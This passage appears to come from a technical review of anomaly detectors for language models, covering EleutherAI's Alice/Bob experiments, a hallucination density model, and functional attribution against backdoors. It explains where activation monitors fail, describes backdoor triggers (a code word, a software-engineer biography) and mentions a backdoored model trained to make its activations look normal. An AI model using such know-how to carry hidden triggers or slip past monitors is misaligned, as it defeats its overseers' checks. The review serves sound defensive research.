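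In a later update, EleutherAI suggests that fine-tuning or the prompt style had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned. Suppose Alice examples now lie at 3 along some direction and Bob examples at 1, while the flow's density still peaks around 0. Bob's examples then get the higher density because they are closer to 0. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem because it measures from the new Alice mean.

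The subtraction results fit this account. Density had an AUROC of 0.906 at layer 23, but the average over layers was only 0.507. If that average covers just the two layers named in the update, 23 and 29, the AUROC at layer 29 was about 0.11. Bob's examples would then have had the higher density in nearly nine out of ten pairs at layer 29, so the activations would have separated the two groups well, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector was designed for.

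This result is a strong reason for caution about reusing a density model after fine-tuning, but weak evidence against density in general. The better score was also a density, that of a single Gaussian fitted to the right data. Johnston and colleagues did not report results for a flow trained on the trusted examples, which would have been a fairer test.

The update also describes the first score as the density of the transformed vector, without the expansion term needed to get the density of the original activation, so the test measured density in the flow's coordinates. Including the term might have changed the ranking, but it would not have corrected for the shift.

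The flow's extra flexibility brought no benefit even with the Mahalanobis distance, as EleutherAI could not distinguish the flow's performance from that of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations from the same layers.

### The distance between the two groups

The best predictor of success was how far apart the activations of the two groups lay. EleutherAI measured this at each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr(Σ)

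S is the squared distance between the mean activations of the Alice and Bob test examples, divided by the total variance of the combined groups. No detector did well where S was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1.

A simple calculation gives similar limits. Suppose both groups follow Gaussians in 4,096 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trusted mean equals that of the Alice test examples. At a separation of S = 0.01, the group means are 6.4 standard deviations apart. This adds 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance of a typical Bob example. The squared distance varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 90, so the AUROC is 0.62. At S = 0.1, the separation adds 420 and the AUROC is 0.999. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the agreement with the measured limits is partly luck, but one would expect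 the steep rise between them.

SciQ was an exception, with low AUROCs despite well-separated groups. More than 99% of the correct answers in its trusted data were "true", and more than 99% in its test data were "false", so every test example could look unusual, whether it was Alice's or Bob's. This can't be the full explanation, because the correct answers in the population dataset changed just as drastically and several detectors still worked well there on Mistral. EleutherAI's layer 16 plots for population suggest that they worked because the difference between Alice and Bob and the difference between easy and hard questions did not hide each other. Bob's examples separated from Alice's along the direction of greatest variation, while easy and hard questions differed mainly along the direction of second-greatest variation.

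The smaller separation between Llama's groups also helps explain why it was harder to monitor than Mistral. Detection was poor on Llama's non-arithmetic datasets, even though the model had learned the faulty rules for population and sentiment. Quantum entropy, with all layers combined, scored 0.538 and 0.789 on these two datasets. A model can therefore learn a faulty way of answering without its activations moving far enough for these methods to detect the change.

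An operator can't use S as an advance warning, because computing it requires labelled Bob examples. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute, since it can be computed without these labels, but it explained only about a fifth of the variation in S.

Changing the anomaly score mattered less than changing the model or the dataset. On Mistral, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across datasets and layers. On Llama, the correlation was 0.99 between the Mahalanobis distance and a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data. Scores that depend on activations in different ways therefore succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

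Attribution patching gave a more independent signal. It estimates how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if one replaced part of its internal computation, such as the output of one attention head, with an average value. For Mistral on NLI, a local outlier factor detector scored 0.957 using these estimates and 0.513 using activations. But the estimates did worse on some other datasets, and simply combining them with activations did not improve the average score.

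Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but are too inconsistent for high-stakes use. EleutherAI gave the work lower priority after the results on Llama.

### A density model trained on hallucinations

One response to poor separation is to change the coordinates so that known anomalies move away from normal data. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) does this for hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. A small network reduces a language model's final-layer activations at the last token to a vector z of 128 numbers. A probabilistic circuit then assigns z a density. The circuit builds a distribution over many variables from one-dimensional distributions by repeated sums and products. Each one-dimensional distribution mixes a Gaussian, a Laplace and a t-distribution to allow for heavy tails.

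Training used 250 factual answers and 250 hallucinated ones. It adjusts both networks to minimise

0.8 × [−log p(z⁺)] + 0.2 × max(0, 5 + log p(z⁻) − log p(z⁺))

averaged over the examples, where z⁺ comes from a factual answer and z⁻ from a hallucinated one. The first term raises the density of factual answers. The second penalises the model unless the factual answer's log-density is at least 5 higher than the hallucinated one's.

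The table gives AUROCs on questions held out from training. CoQA and SQuAD contain questions about a supplied passage, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

| Language model | CoQA | SQuAD v2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
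| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The results are strong outside TruthfulQA. Averages over the four datasets were between 0.88 and 0.92, compared with 0.67 to 0.87 for HaloScope, the best competing method. But HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers, so some of the advantage may come from using labels. None of the competing methods was an ordinary classifier trained on the same labelled activations, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether modelling density adds anything.

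The score is also not a density of the original activations, and is better understood as a learned score in coordinates chosen with the help of anomalies. Shrinking all 128 coordinates by half would raise every log-density by 89 without separating factual answers from hallucinations any better, so the first training term partly rewards a change of scale. Each coordinate's log-density also has a learned multiplier between 0 and 1, so the total probability need not equal 1. The method does not need to assume that anomalies are spread evenly, but it is not guaranteed to detect kinds of error absent from the 250 examples. Johnston and colleagues had little success with a related approach. Their classifier, trained to recognise common misconceptions, separated Bob from Alice with an average AUROC of only 0.642.

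Nielsen and colleagues use the score to decide when to change the model's next token. They normally choose the cut-off that gives the best F1 on labelled validation answers. For multiple-choice questions they use the median score instead, which flags half of the choices regardless of how many are false. If 10% of a set were false and the ranking were perfect, a median cut-off would still flag 44% of the true answers.

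The cut-off can matter even when the ranking is good. On Llama 3.2 1B, the detector triggered a change on 78% of prompts on average. The tests of these changes used equal numbers of prompts that the model had originally answered correctly and incorrectly. If the 78% refers to those prompts, the detector triggered a change on at least 56% of the prompts the model had answered correctly.

### Comparing responses to small changes in the weights

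*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026) replaces activation density with a different measure of similarity. It assumes that if the same internal mechanism handles two inputs, a slight change to the model's weights should affect the model's behavior on both in similar ways.

1. Collect trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model by taking small, partly random steps away from its trained weights while keeping its performance on normal data high.
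3. For each copy, compute the loss on every trusted example and on the test input. The loss measures how improbable the copy finds a given answer. For the test input, this is the answer the original model gave, so the method needs no correct answer.
4. Correlate the test input's losses with those of each trusted example, and average the correlations. Flag the input if the average is low.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on four copies. A test input with losses of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, because each loss is higher by the same 0.2. A test input with losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 has a correlation of 0. The method ignores the size of the loss and uses only how it changes from copy to copy.

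The main language-model tests used backdoors, which make a model respond abnormally to a trigger. In the simple version, a code word in the prompt makes the model answer with a fixed hostile phrase. In the complex version, the trigger is a user biography describing a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs, and its third column shows the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Language model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
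|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, code word, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, code word, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code word, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer, 16,384 training examples | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The biggest gain was on the software engineer, where the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. The method also detected a backdoor in a model trained to make its activations look normal.

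These tests are easier than the Alice and Bob problem in one important way, because the abnormal answer is always the same hostile phrase. Any reader would notice it, and functional attribution uses that answer to compute the loss. The high scores may therefore partly reflect the unusual output rather than the mechanism behind it.

A test on EleutherAI's addition task avoids this problem, since both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". With trusted examples from Alice alone, a version of the method that compares all the test examples with one another separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and activation-based detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition in the harder version of the task. A test on population or sentiment with Llama, where those detectors failed, would be more informative.

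Functional attribution is also slow. On Gemma 2 2B it took about 12 seconds per example on one high-end graphics card, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B it took 26 seconds. The paper proposes running a fast activation detector with a loose cut-off first, then applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. This would save most of the computation, but the first detector would still miss any faulty reasoning that produces normal-looking activations.
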